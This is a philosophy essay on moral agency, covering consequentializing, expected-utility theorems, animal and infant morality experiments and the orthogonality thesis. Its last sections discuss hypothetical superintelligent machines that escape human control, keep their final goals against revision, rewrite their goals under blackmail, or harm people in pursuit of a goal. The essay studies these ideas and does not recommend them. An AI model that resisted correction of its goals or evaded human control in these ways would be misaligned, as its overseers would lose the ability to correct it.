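In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consequentializing*, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Suppose Abe has promised to meet his sister at the station. Bert and Carl have promised to help a friend move house, but they will stay in the pub unless Abe fetches them, which would make him miss his sister's train.

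| | Abe breaks his promise | Abe keeps his promise |
|---|---|---|
| Every broken promise costs 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Abe's own costs 10, anyone else's costs 1 | 10 | 2 |

If we score the badness of every broken promise as 1, Abe gets the lower total by breaking his promise to meet his sister. Most people think he should meet her anyway, and if he does, he seems to be following a rule instead of maximising. But if we score his own breach as 10, keeping his promise gives the lower total, so the rule-keeper also counts as a maximiser.

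Abe's preferences about risk could show that he gives his own broken promise 10 times the weight of someone else's. Suppose he is indifferent between one other person certainly breaking a promise and a one in ten chance of breaking one himself. If no breach has a utility of 0 and his own has a utility of −10, then the other person's must have a utility of 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 0 = −1. If the utilities of separate breaches add up, he will keep his promise to meet his sister when breaking it would prevent nine other people from breaking theirs, but not when it would prevent eleven.

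### Moral agents who do not fit

Some people would keep the promise however many others were about to break theirs. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes one way to treat such absolute rules as maximising, in which each person should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. This works if she knows what will happen, but not if she faces risk. A one in a million chance of lying still has infinite expected disvalue, so she could not prefer it to lying for certain. She also violates Continuity, since she would not accept any chance of lying, however small, in return for a minor benefit.

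Few people may be as absolute as this. Many say that they would accept no risk of death for ten dollars, yet they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note. But some ordinary preferences also fail to fit the theorem. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices similar to these, which use a hundred numbered tickets:

- In the first choice, you can have $2,400 for certain, or a lottery with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing.
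- In the second, you can have 34 tickets for $2,400 or 33 tickets for $2,500, and the remaining tickets win nothing.

Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33 tickets for $2,500 in the second. No utilities fit both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. Philosophers disagree about whether these people are irrational, but nobody thinks they are less responsible for what they do. The same is true of someone who violates Completeness because they cannot say whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to live to sixty. Moral agents therefore do not have to be expected-utility maximisers, even if some are.

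### Turning duties into outcomes

Some philosophers have tried to show that moral theories are theories of maximising. According to act-consequentialism, an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. To consequentialise a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. James Dreier's recipe, quoted in *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011), is to take whatever features of an action the theory treats as relevant and count them among the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

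Douglas Portmore thinks that consequentialising can improve a theory as well as translate it. He finds it compelling that it is always permissible to bring about the outcome one ought to prefer. On his view, Abe ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his own promise, because he has a special responsibility for his own actions. This gives the 10 a justification beyond producing the desired verdict.

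Brown proved that the recipe does not work for every theory if consequentialism means that everyone should maximise the same thing. He showed that a theory is consequentialist in this sense exactly when it meets three conditions. It must permit the same choices to everyone who faces the same options, and it must always permit at least one option. If it permits one option and forbids another in some situation, it must never permit the second where the first is also available. We can then rank the options by counting one as at least as good as another if the theory permits it when only those two are available. The three conditions ensure that this ranking has no gaps or cycles and that it matches the theory's verdicts when there are more than two options.

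Abe's theory fails the first condition. On his ranking, the outcome where he meets his sister and the other two stay in the pub has a badness score of 2. On Bert's, it scores 11, because Bert's own breach adds 10 and Carl's adds 1. Bert would rank the outcome where Abe breaks his promise far higher, so there is no single ranking that both should maximise. One might reply that they share the goal of keeping their own promises, just as two runners share the goal of winning. Brown answers that if one ranking fits this shared goal, many do, because how Abe's successes compare with Bert's makes no difference to anyone's choices. Nathan Howard disagrees, arguing in *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* that consequentialists can accommodate rules like Abe's without making value relative to the agent.

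A theory fails Brown's second condition if it allows situations where every option is wrong. The third condition excludes theories that ask people only to do well enough. Suppose a charity's manager may choose any programme that produces at least 80 per cent of the best available total well-being. If the programmes would produce 120, 100 and 80, she must reach 96, so she may choose the programme worth 100 but not the one worth 80. If the best programme closes and one worth 60 replaces it, she must reach only 80, so she may choose either the programme worth 100 or the one worth 80. The first case implies that 100 ranks above 80, while the second implies that they rank equally.

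Brown's first condition is compatible with describing Abe as a maximiser, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns one person at a time, so Abe and Bert can each maximise a different function. The charity's manager is harder to describe as a maximiser, because no single ranking of the programmes fits what she considers permissible.

### A description that fits everyone

We could count the manager as an optimiser by including the alternatives she turned down in each outcome. The programme worth 80 would then be one outcome when the best alternative is worth 120 and another when it is worth 100. But if we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, anything can count as an optimiser. We could give a utility of 1 to whatever a person actually does and 0 to everything else, or say that the flood at the mouth of the river maximised its obedience to the laws of physics. If "optimiser"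 covers floods, we learn nothing about the gunman by calling him one. Brown similarly worries that if every moral theory counted as consequentialist, saying that right acts maximise the good would mean only that right acts are right.

Dreier accepts something close to this. He thinks a theory and its consequentialist counterpart differ only as 100 degrees Celsius differs from 212 degrees Fahrenheit. But redescription also works in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a utilitarian theory can become a Kantian one if we assume that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure. By the same method, a paperclip maximiser can be described as always obeying a duty to make as many paperclips as possible. Nobody would conclude from this that it has a sense of duty, so the reverse redescription should not persuade anyone that Abe works like a paperclip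 maximiser.

Two descriptions can also agree about what someone should do but give different reasons for it. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The philosopher Christopher Howard thinks killing him would be wrong because you owe him respect. He objects that a consequentialiser has to appeal to your preference for keeping your own hands clean, which sounds self-indulgent. Consequentialisers can reply that you ought to have this preference because you owe the man respect. That reply may save the theory, but it does not show that someone who refuses to kill him is thinking about her preferences. She may be thinking only about him, and if moral agents must act for moral reasons, it matters which of these motivates her.

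### Fitting the description and working that way

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two ways of using the expected-utility rule. One can start with an agent's utilities and use them to help determine what it should prefer and choose, or start with the preferences it already has and derive utilities that summarise them.

The machine in the paperclip factory works in the first way. An engineer could change what it does by changing the numbers it stores. Abe's 10 came from his preferences, and there may be nothing in his head that corresponds to it. He might remember that his sister is waiting and set off without thinking of Bert and Carl. To change what he does, you would have to talk to him, perhaps by pointing out that his sister can easily take a taxi.

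According to another reference article, *Decision Theory*, rational people "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility, and need not even have the concept. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that representation theorems cannot establish what utilities are, or justify the rule that people should maximise them. Calling something a goal-directed optimiser is a claim about how it works, and such a theorem does not show that Abe works that way, even if all his preferences fit it.

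But choosing by comparing outcomes does not disqualify anyone from being a moral agent. A conscientious utilitarian might add up everyone's expected happiness before each important decision, and she would be as answerable for her choices as Abe is for his. A ticket barrier follows rules without comparing outcomes, but that does not make it a moral agent. So the way a choice is made can't be the whole difference between moral agents and optimisers, though it matters whether the agent understands what it is comparing.

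### What the goal is about

A moral agent doesn't need a good goal, because the gunman is a moral agent and his goal is to kill people. The utilitarian's goal of making other people happy is certainly better than the goal of making paperclips, but that may not be why she is a moral agent.

A good goal isn't enough either. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, a machine built to produce as much pleasure and as little pain as possible has a goal that concerns people. But it might calculate that they would enjoy simple pleasures more after a lobotomy, and start lobotomising them. If they begged it to stop and argued that a life needs more than pleasure, it would count their distress against the operation but have no way to consider whether they were right.

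Abe's goal also differs from the paperclip maximiser's in that it gives special weight to his own conduct. The paperclip maximiser will shut down its own factory if another can make better use of the iron, but Abe will not break his promise just because that would lead to more promises being kept overall. Many moral rules have this feature, but a machine can follow one without being a moral agent. An engineer could easily program it to give its own breaches of a rule ten times the weight of anyone else's.

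### A standard that reasoning can change

An optimiser pursues a fixed quantity. The theorem concerns a person's preferences at one time, so it does not show that the quantity Abe maximises stays fixed. If his sister persuades him that he has been careless with other people, his own breach might lower an outcome's value by 20 tomorrow, instead of by 10 as it does today. His preferences could meet the four conditions on both days, and he would then count as a maximiser each day, but of a different quantity.

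A machine's standard can change too. An engineer could raise the second factory machine's deduction for poisoning the neighbours from 1,000 to 5,000, but the machine would have no part in the decision. Abe, by contrast, changes his standard because he comes to see a reason to. Frankfurt and Korsgaard describe this ability when they write about reflection.

A proposal for "free agents" suggests how a machine might acquire something similar. The machine would model the states the world could be in and the actions that lead from one to another. It would also have an evaluation, which gives each state a number, initially chosen by the designer, that makes the machine more or less likely to move there. So far this is an ordinary optimiser, but the machine would also have an internal workspace in which to recall, combine and compare information, and it would learn by experience how to reason there.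 Its conclusions could alter its evaluation as well as its model. In a simple enough environment, it might never learn to reason, and its evaluation would then stay as the designer set it.

A machine that reasons about value also needs some way for its conclusions to affect what it does. The proposal illustrates one solution with a robot whose programmers have made it believe that yellow is the most important colour. At first the belief has no effect, because separate rules control the robot's actions. Another mechanism then detects conflicts between those actions and the robot's beliefs about value, and rewrites the rules so that on New Year's Eve the robot picks yellow shoes instead of red ones. A free agent would reach its beliefs about value through its own reasoning, but its designer would still have supplied the mechanism that makes it act on them. The example therefore does not show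 that reasoning alone can motivate an agent.

One reader of the proposal asked how such a machine would be any freer than an expected-utility maximiser, except that its changes would be harder to predict. A single enormous utility function could cover the whole process, including every revision. The author replied that one could also describe the process as obeying the laws of physics, but that it is more useful to think of the utilities as changing. That answers the objection about description but leaves unclear which changes count as revising a standard. A paperclip maximiser that altered its evaluation only to get more paperclips would not have revised its standard. A free agent must be able to conclude that its original goal was a mistake, even when giving up that goal does nothing to serve it.

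Another critic doubted that this ability would lead a free agent to morality. The author had cited humanity's moral progress as a reason for optimism, and suggested that a free agent built five hundred years ago would have condemned witch-hunts if it had "just a hint of moral understanding". The critic replied that most people start with much in common, so the starting evaluation may matter more than the reasoning. He asked whether a society of only intelligent sociopaths would make the same progress. He also recalled stories in which sociopaths who were taught to care about others instead learned how other people's values work and used that knowledge to manipulate them.

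These stories were only half-remembered, but the forced-choice study with prisoners makes the possibility easy to believe. A sociopath who studies kindness to find easier victims has improved his model of the world without changing his values. He might have been able to change them but seen no reason to, in which case he is a moral agent with bad values. Or he may be unable to treat anything he learns about other people as a reason to change his aims. We couldn't tell which is true just by watching him manipulate people.

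## How little intelligence moral conduct needs: animals and infants

In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, the philosopher Mark Rowlands (2012) describes an elephant called Grace who tries to help the dying matriarch of another family. He remarks that if Grace were human, we would not hesitate to credit her with concern for the matriarch. Abe can change his standards when his sister gives him a reason to, but Grace presumably never asks whether her standards are right.

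If a being that cares about others but cannot question its own motives can still act morally, moral conduct takes much less intelligence than Kant or Frankfurt supposed. It could still be true that only highly intelligent beings can be moral agents, because a moral agent must also be answerable for what it does. But high intelligence, if it matters at all, would then matter for being answerable and not for having moral motives. Nearly all human adults can both care about others and question their own motives, so they are little help in testing this. Animals and infants are better test cases because they may be able to do the first without the second.

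### Moral motives without responsibility

Rowlands calls a being a moral subject if moral considerations at least sometimes move it to act. A moral subject is not a moral agent unless it is also responsible for what it does. In an interview, IAI's *Animal Morality*, Rowlands dismisses the medieval practice of trying and executing animals as silly. He thinks Grace's motive was moral, but not that she deserved a medal for it.

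People already make a similar distinction about children. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Merseyside murdered a toddler, James Bulger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) summarises Rowlands's view of the case. Rowlands thinks the boys' age counts against treating them as full moral agents. But they admitted planning to kill a child, and he thinks their motives were evil however little responsibility they bore.

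Rowlands argues that an animal can have a moral motive without any concept of right and wrong if its emotions track what is good or bad about a situation. Suppose that a rat reliably becomes distressed when a companion is distressed, and that this feeling reliably makes it help. Rowlands holds that the rat's feeling is about the companion's distress and has a moral content, roughly that this creature's distress is bad. The rat cannot consider whether that is true, but on his account it still acts for a moral reason, because the badness of its companion's situation leads it to help.

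Reliable tracking is a weak requirement. The heating program in the care home detects cold bedrooms, which are bad for old people, and warms them, yet few people would say that it has a moral motive. Rowlands can exclude the program because he is talking about emotions and it has none. But then his argument depends on what feeling adds to tracking, and Véliz and Semler disagreed about much the same question.

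### Korsgaard's reply and the case against it

Christine Korsgaard accepts that animals act on purposes. A chimpanzee that wants termites, for example, may choose a suitable stick and fish them out of their mound. But she thinks a chimpanzee cannot ask whether it ought to pursue its purposes. For her, morality consists in acting on judgements of what one ought to do, so an animal's kindness is not yet moral. Monkeys and dolphins can apparently monitor how uncertain they are, which is a simple way of thinking about one's own thinking, but it falls far short of asking whether one should feel as one does.

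Rowlands reconstructs the reasoning behind views like hers. A motive gives a creature a moral reason only if it makes sense to say that the creature should act on the motive or resist it. That makes sense only if the creature can control the motive, which requires being able to scrutinise it. Rowlands disputes the last step. If a dog cannot control its anger, a thought about the anger will help only if the dog can control what that thought does, so the question of control arises again at the higher level. Watson made a similar objection to Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires.

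The objection shows that noticing a motive does not in itself give anyone power over it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, notices his craving and wants to resist it, but takes the drug anyway. But this leaves open whether a creature could have power over a motive without noticing it. Schrynemakers (2022) argues in *Animal Morality* that it could, because animals can select between motives unconsciously. A hungry chimpanzee might hold back from food while a stronger male is watching, for example, without thinking about its hunger as a motive. Schrynemakers thinks this is enough control for moral motives, but that animals do not deserve praise or blame, because they are not aware of their reasons as reasons.

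Other philosophers, including Susana Monsó and Kristin Andrews, argue that people often act morally without reflecting. We admire someone who jumps into a river to save a stranger, and we don't think less of her for not asking whether she should. A follower of Korsgaard can answer that the rescuer was able to ask, whereas Grace never could. That is a real difference, but the follower must still explain what the rescuer's unused ability contributed to the rescue.

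Critics also accuse Kantians of confusing what gives moral requirements their authority with what a creature needs to respond to the things they protect. Even if Korsgaard is right that reflection gives the requirements their authority, a creature might not have to reflect to respond in this way, just as people knew that murder was wrong before any philosopher explained why.

Tom Sorell, a philosopher sceptical about moral behaviour in animals, requires less. For an animal's conduct to be moral, he holds, certain kinds of reason must produce it, but the animal need not think about it in moral terms. Whether an animal meets this requirement depends partly on what motivated it, which experimenters have tried to find out.

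### Monkeys that refused food

In 1964 the psychiatrist Jules Masserman and his colleagues trained fifteen rhesus monkeys to pull chains for food. They then changed one chain so that pulling it also gave another monkey an electric shock. Ten of the fifteen came to prefer the harmless chain, although it brought them less food. Another of the fifteen, according to an article for IAI, refused food for twelve days and nearly starved.

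The monkeys may have been concerned about the animal receiving the shocks, or have found its reaction so unpleasant to watch that they preferred to go hungry. *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis* notes that in Russell Church's 1959 experiment, rats also stopped pressing a lever for food if it shocked a neighbour. In both experiments an animal could spare itself an unpleasant sight by doing nothing, so the results do not separate concern for others from discomfort. An animal that made an effort to help when it could have walked away would be stronger evidence of concern.

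### Rats and the plastic tube

In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with a cagemate locked in a plastic tube. With some effort, the free rat could tip over the tube's door. The pairs had one session a day for twelve days, and the rats that learned to open the door took about a week. By the end, 23 of the 30 free rats were regularly opening it within minutes. Only 5 of 40 did so in the control groups, which had an empty tube, a tube containing a toy rat, or an empty tube and a free cagemate behind a screen.

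In another version, the arena had a second tube with five chocolate chips inside. The rats opened both tubes about equally quickly and left their cagemates an average of one and a half chips. Rats that had the chocolate to themselves ate nearly all of it.

To test whether the rats only wanted company, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues rearranged the apparatus so that the trapped rat escaped into a separate arena and the two could not meet. Nine rats kept opening the door for a cagemate for about four weeks, but gradually stopped opening it when the tube was empty.

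These nine rats had already spent twelve days opening the door in an arrangement that did bring them company. In 2014 Alan Silberberg and his colleagues tried the separated arrangement with rats that had no such experience, and those rats did not keep opening the door. Silberberg concluded that the original rats had been seeking company. Habit may also have played a part, since *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* reports that rats which had repeatedly freed a companion kept opening the box when it was empty. But habit can't fully explain the nine rats' behaviour, because they eventually stopped opening an empty tube.

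Later experiments have not resolved the disagreement. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019, *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*) found that rats opened the door sooner and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube, but a rat would do that whether it wanted to help or wanted company. Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026, *Animal empathy reconsidered*) cite one study in which rats helped even when the two could not meet afterwards, and another in which they stopped helping when they couldn't.

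A similar dispute arose over experiments that used a different method. Sato and colleagues reported in 2015 that rats would open a door to let a companion out of water, and that they learned to do it faster if they had been in the water themselves, which looks like empathy based on experience. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues found that rats preferred releasing a wet rat to releasing a dry one, but their further experiments traced this preference to the rats' attraction to company and to being near the pool, rather than to empathy.

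Silberberg also took part in a study that questioned whether the rat in the tube needed rescuing. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, locked eight rats in the same model of tube for about 18 minutes a day over four or five days, and then left the tube open. On the last day these rats spent about 20 per cent of their time inside, although the tube covered less than 7 per cent of the floor. In an earlier experiment, rats had learned to press a lever to get back into a tube they had been locked in. Rats burrow, so a tube may appeal to them.

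These results weaken the case for empathy, but an animal could like a burrow it can leave and still dislike being locked in one. Rats that had never been locked in spent about 40 per cent of the last day in the tube, twice as long as rats that had been, but with eight rats in each group the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers found a larger, statistically significant difference in hamsters, and suggest that boredom might explain it. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had also detected alarm calls in about 15 per cent of recordings with a trapped rat, compared with 3 to 5 per cent when the tube was empty or held a toy. Nugroho and colleagues reply that such calls are an unreliable sign of distress.

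In *Complex Housing, but Not Maternal Deprivation Affects Motivation*, Kalamari and colleagues (2021) first trapped rats in a cylinder too small to turn round in. The trapped rats were certainly distressed, as they struggled and soiled themselves, but the free rats kept away and did not help. Nugroho and colleagues take this as evidence against empathy. But the free rats may have been too upset by the others' distress to help, as also happens with people. Kalamari and colleagues used a larger container in their main experiment, and thought the results suggested that rats respond to a trapped cagemate's distress.

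Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded, more cautiously than many who cite them, that the rats acted to end distress, which might have been the trapped rat's or their own. If it was their own, the rats resemble a man who comforts a crying baby because he can't stand the noise. He helps, but not because the baby is unhappy. Rowlands's argument applies only if a rat's distress is directed at its companion, and the experiments have not established that it is.

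### Infants who watched a climber

Researchers have also looked for early signs of morality in infants. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second character then pushed the climber up, and on other occasions a third pushed it down. Given a choice between the helper and the hinderer, all twelve six-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants of that age cannot state a rule or examine a motive, so the study suggested that evaluating how others behave takes very little intelligence.

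Attempts to repeat the study gave mixed results. Pontificia Universidad Javeriana's description of a later replication project, ManyBabies4, lists two successes, one of them by the original researchers, and three failures. ManyBabies4, a large collaboration that included Hamlin, tested infants at 37 laboratories and used video instead of a live puppet show. The analysis included 567 infants aged between about five and ten months. Among those who watched a helper and a hinderer, 49 per cent chose the helper, roughly the share expected by chance.

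*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, the resulting paper, concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later, or does not exist. The switch to video might have affected the result, but Hamlin reported the preference in a 2015 study that also used video. For now, the hill experiment is poor evidence that infants in their first year have a moral sense.

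Even a firm preference would have shown only that infants like helpers. An adult might sit next to the friendlier of two strangers without thinking the other had done anything wrong, and an infant could reach for the helper in the same way.

### How responsibility grows

Strawson observed that children become responsible without crossing any clear line, but the law has to draw one somewhere. English law set the age of criminal responsibility at ten, so the boys who killed James Bulger were just old enough to stand trial. Because they were under fourteen, the law at the time also required prosecutors to prove that each boy knew the act was seriously wrong. The jury convicted both.

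Some recent accounts hold that responsibility also depends on the situation. A six-year-old girl may be answerable for hitting her brother, since she knows that it hurts and can usually stop herself, but not for repeating a family secret if she could not have known the consequences. Dorna Behdadi has extended this approach to animals. Behdadi argues that a dog takes part in the practice of holding one another responsible if it learns the rules of the house and responds to its owner's praise or anger, though its part is more limited than a human adult's.

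Wild animals are a harder case. A chimpanzee named Duane repeatedly tried to lead a female, Lola, away from their group. When she did not follow, he beat her and threw her from a tree, and she died of her injuries. Chimpanzees can restrain their impulses and foresee many of the effects of their actions. On Strawson's account, resentment is a response to ill will or indifference, and Duane seems to have been indifferent to whether Lola lived. Some philosophers conclude that he is responsible for killing her, even if he had no concept of wrongness.

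Holding Duane responsible may seem to imply that humans should punish him, which sounds absurd. Defenders of animal responsibility answer that people can judge an act wrong without being entitled to punish it, as they often do when a foreign government mistreats its citizens. Others suggest that chimpanzees are responsible only to one another. But many people praised Binti Jua, a gorilla at an American zoo, for protecting a three-year-old boy who had fallen into her enclosure. If a gorilla can deserve praise from humans, a chimpanzee can presumably deserve blame from them.

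The comparison with foreign governments deals with punishment but not with Watson's point that to resent someone is to address a demand to them. Officials who mistreat citizens can understand the demand to stop, whether or not they comply. Duane could learn that attacking females leads to trouble, but we have no good evidence that he could understand he owed Lola better treatment. So we can say his indifference was his own, much as Talbert says of the psychopath's contempt, and still doubt that he is accountable for it.

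### What further evidence could settle

Evidence of what motivates an animal does not necessarily show what it understands. A rat could care about a trapped cagemate with no idea that leaving it there would be wrong, while a chimpanzee could recognise that another had broken a rule and not care who got hurt.

Researchers have also looked for signs of moral understanding in animals. Capuchin monkeys became less willing to do a task for cucumber when a partner received a grape, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. They may have thought the arrangement unfair, or they may just have expected something better from the experimenter. Captive chimpanzees looked longer at videos of chimpanzees killing an infant than at videos of adults fighting or hunting monkeys. That might reflect a rule against harming infants, but animals also look longer at things that surprise them. It would be stronger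 evidence if chimpanzees punished a wrong done to another, since a victim who hits back may only be angry at being harmed. The evidence that animals punish wrongs done to others is mixed at best.

Even if better experiments resolved these uncertainties, philosophers might still disagree about whether animals act morally. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that apes feel empathy and sympathy, but he was reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being because he saw little evidence that animals judge actions that do not affect them. Rowlands uses much the same evidence to argue that some animals are moral subjects. Korsgaard could accept that Grace cared about the matriarch and still deny that caring is enough. Some researchers therefore want to stop asking whether animals are moral and instead study particular abilities, such as consoling others or following a group's rules.

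Calling an animal a moral subject could still affect how people think they should treat it. *Animal Morality* (Monsó, Benz-Schwarzburg and Bremhorst, 2018) argues that moral subjects are entitled to opportunities to develop their moral capacities. That would count against keeping a social animal alone, where it has nobody to care for. However, someone who rejected the label could reach the same conclusion because the animal wants to look after others.

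### Moral agency by degrees

Simoneau-Gilbert proposes that moral agency comes in degrees rather than beginning at a threshold, that it has several components, and that it is separable from moral responsibility. An animal could then have some moral agency without being blameworthy.

Her proposal is more plausible if the components do not form a single scale. Newen and colleagues treat empathy this way, separately assessing how well an animal registers another's feelings, situation and thoughts, how flexibly it responds, and how well it coordinates with others. Each species then has a profile instead of a score. They suggest that rats have some form of empathy, though less than a person who cooks a lonely neighbour her favourite meal. In a similar profile of moral agency, Grace might do well on concern for others and very badly on judging her own motives. A clever psychopath might do badly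 on concern but predict exactly which acts other people will condemn. Asking which of the two is more of a moral agent overall would not be informative.

However, if moral agency always increased with understanding, a brilliant lawyer would be more of a moral agent than the slow-witted man who is ashamed of his temper, and few people would accept that. Rawls answered a similar worry about equality by pointing out that all points inside a circle are equally inside it, however far they are from the edge. By the same reasoning, moral agency could increase through childhood and then level off, so that adults with very different abilities are all full moral agents.

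This reintroduces a kind of threshold, though it may be blurred and most people pass it before adulthood. An ordinary adolescent who cares about others, can control himself and understands a complaint has passed it or is close to it. Greater intelligence might help him foresee the effects of his actions, and so make him responsible for more in a particular case, but it would not make him more of a moral agent.

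## Whether greater intelligence brings moral motivation

Becoming more intelligent might still make an adolescent behave better. He might notice, for example, that he makes excuses for himself that he would never accept from his brother. According to the sufficiency claim, enough intelligence would by itself make a being act well.

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer has cautiously hoped that greater intelligence will bring moral motivation. He compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who start justifying their conduct to others cannot decide in advance how far the argument will take them. They may conclude that other people's interests matter as much as their own. In *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), Singer suggested that if highly developed reason makes beings better able to take this impartial view, a superintelligence might do good even without any special effort to ensure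 it. The existence of brilliant criminals does not refute this suggestion, because Singer can reply that they were not intelligent enough.

### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

The best-known denial that greater intelligence brings moral motivation is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal can go with almost any degree of intelligence. "Almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for a complicated goal, and Bostrom notes that a mind able to modify itself would not stay intelligent for long if it urgently wanted to be stupid.

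The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible, not how easy they are to build or how likely they are to occur. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Stuart Armstrong worded his version of the thesis as if high intelligence were about equally likely to accompany any motivation. The mere possibility of a paperclip maximiser refutes the sufficiency claim if that claim means that a superintelligence would necessarily act well. If it means only that a superintelligence would probably act well, its defenders can accept that possibility and still deny that a paperclip maximiser will ever exist.

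The main reason to accept the thesis is that planning can serve any goal. An engineer could make the machine in the paperclip factory produce vaccines by changing its utility function, without changing how it predicts and searches. Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* builds on this idea, arguing first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. It then argues that humans able to build a machine as intelligent as themselves could give it an extremely broad range of goals, and finally that they could do the same with any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly.

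Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis too. If beliefs never move anyone without a desire, nothing a machine discovered about morality could change what it wanted. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's theory, because even if believing that killing is wrong always gave a being some motivation not to kill, a strong enough desire for paperclips could overcome it.

### Four ways to keep a bad goal

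People who fear that a superintelligence would destroy humanity often combine the orthogonality thesis with a second premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. On their view, a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence. If they are right, the two premises together do not show that such a machine would be dangerous.

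Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand, they point out, could think about that goal and give it up. A being that surpassed humans in practically every domain should be able to do the same. Anyone who expects it to keep a pointless or murderous goal would have to say one of four things:

- It is unable to reflect on its goals.
- It is able to reflect on them but does not.
- It reflects on them but never revises them.
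- It revises them but does not act on the revised goals.

Müller and Cannon object that all of these conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers the four options. He rejects the first because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that humans can. He rejects the last because a machine's goal is whatever its actions aim at, so it cannot have a goal that it never acts on. He leaves the second open because, although any intelligent machine would constantly review its instrumental goals, how often it reviewed its final goal might depend on its design. His defence of the orthogonality thesis therefore rests on the third option.

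Suppose something prompts the paperclip maximiser to ask whether it ought to preserve ecosystems instead. It still has its original goal when it makes the comparison, so it will judge both goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. If it expects to make a billion paperclips by keeping its present goal and a thousand by becoming a conservationist, it will keep its present goal, and it will have made no mistake in its reflection.

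Leonard Dung (2024) defends the same reasoning in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, and elsewhere he compares the machine to a footballer. A footballer who wants his own team to win has a reason not to let anyone change his loyalties, since he might then join the opposing side. He could still understand perfectly well why other people support that side.

### When a maximiser would change its mind

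Häggström describes one situation in which the paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems captures it, reads its code and issues an ultimatum. If the paperclip maximiser keeps its goal, the captor will smash it and then destroy every paperclip it finds. If it adopts the captor's goal, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Obeying would lead to far more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its own goal. Häggström adds that this result follows from the two classical versions of decision theory, but apparently not from a newer one designed to make agents immune to this sort of blackmail.

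Bostrom lists less violent cases. A machine might drop part of its utility function because storing that part takes more resources than it is worth. It might also lose profitable deals because nobody trusts it to keep its commitments. It could fix this by adopting a final goal of keeping them and letting others verify that it had done so. It would then keep its promises for their own sake, somewhat as Abe does, even though it adopted this goal to get more paperclips.

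These cases show that a maximiser could acquire a goal that a good person might have. The argument from goal preservation rules out only that it would acquire the goal because the goal was morally better. Many children also start keeping their promises because they want to stay out of trouble, and later come to care about keeping them, so a selfish origin doesn't prevent a motive from becoming a moral one. But unlike a maximiser, a child can change her standards again when someone shows her that they are mistaken.

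The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its interest in paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine which did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. But by this reasoning, nobody could abandon a final goal because it was unworthy. A man who pursued wealth single-mindedly but gave up after his father's death would never have had wealth as a final goal. Häggström's answer is therefore true by definition, and we cannot use it to predict whether a particular machine will change its goal. He concedes that the answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

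He also explains why humans change their goals more easily. He thinks most of us are unsure what our final goals are, so we try out different ones and other people can influence us. The paperclip maximiser is more resolute because it has no such uncertainty, and he says one of its nearest human equivalents is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. On Frankfurt's account, an addict who never considers whether he wants the craving to move him is a wanton, and lacks an ability that most people have.

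Dung also suggests that the human equivalents of a machine's final goal may be basic drives, such as the drives to eat and breathe, which people do not revise either. Yet a person can have such a drive without acting on it. Hunger strikers still feel hungry but refuse food for the sake of a cause, sometimes until they die.

Häggström's argument therefore succeeds against the strongest form of the sufficiency claim. If a system can judge goals only by a fixed standard, greater intelligence will help it apply that standard but will not lead it to adopt a different one. The argument does not show that every highly intelligent system must work this way. Müller and Cannon are right that humans don't seem to, but the ability to think about one's goals does not guarantee a good standard for judging them.

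### If there are moral truths to discover

Müller and Cannon also found it arbitrary to suppose that a superintelligent machine built to win at the board game Go could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, yet could never conclude that killing everyone has negative utility. Häggström replies that greater intelligence makes it easier to reach true conclusions and harder to reach false ones. For the Go machine, "negative utility" just means winning fewer games. Killing everyone need not have that effect, so the machine would be right not to draw that conclusion.

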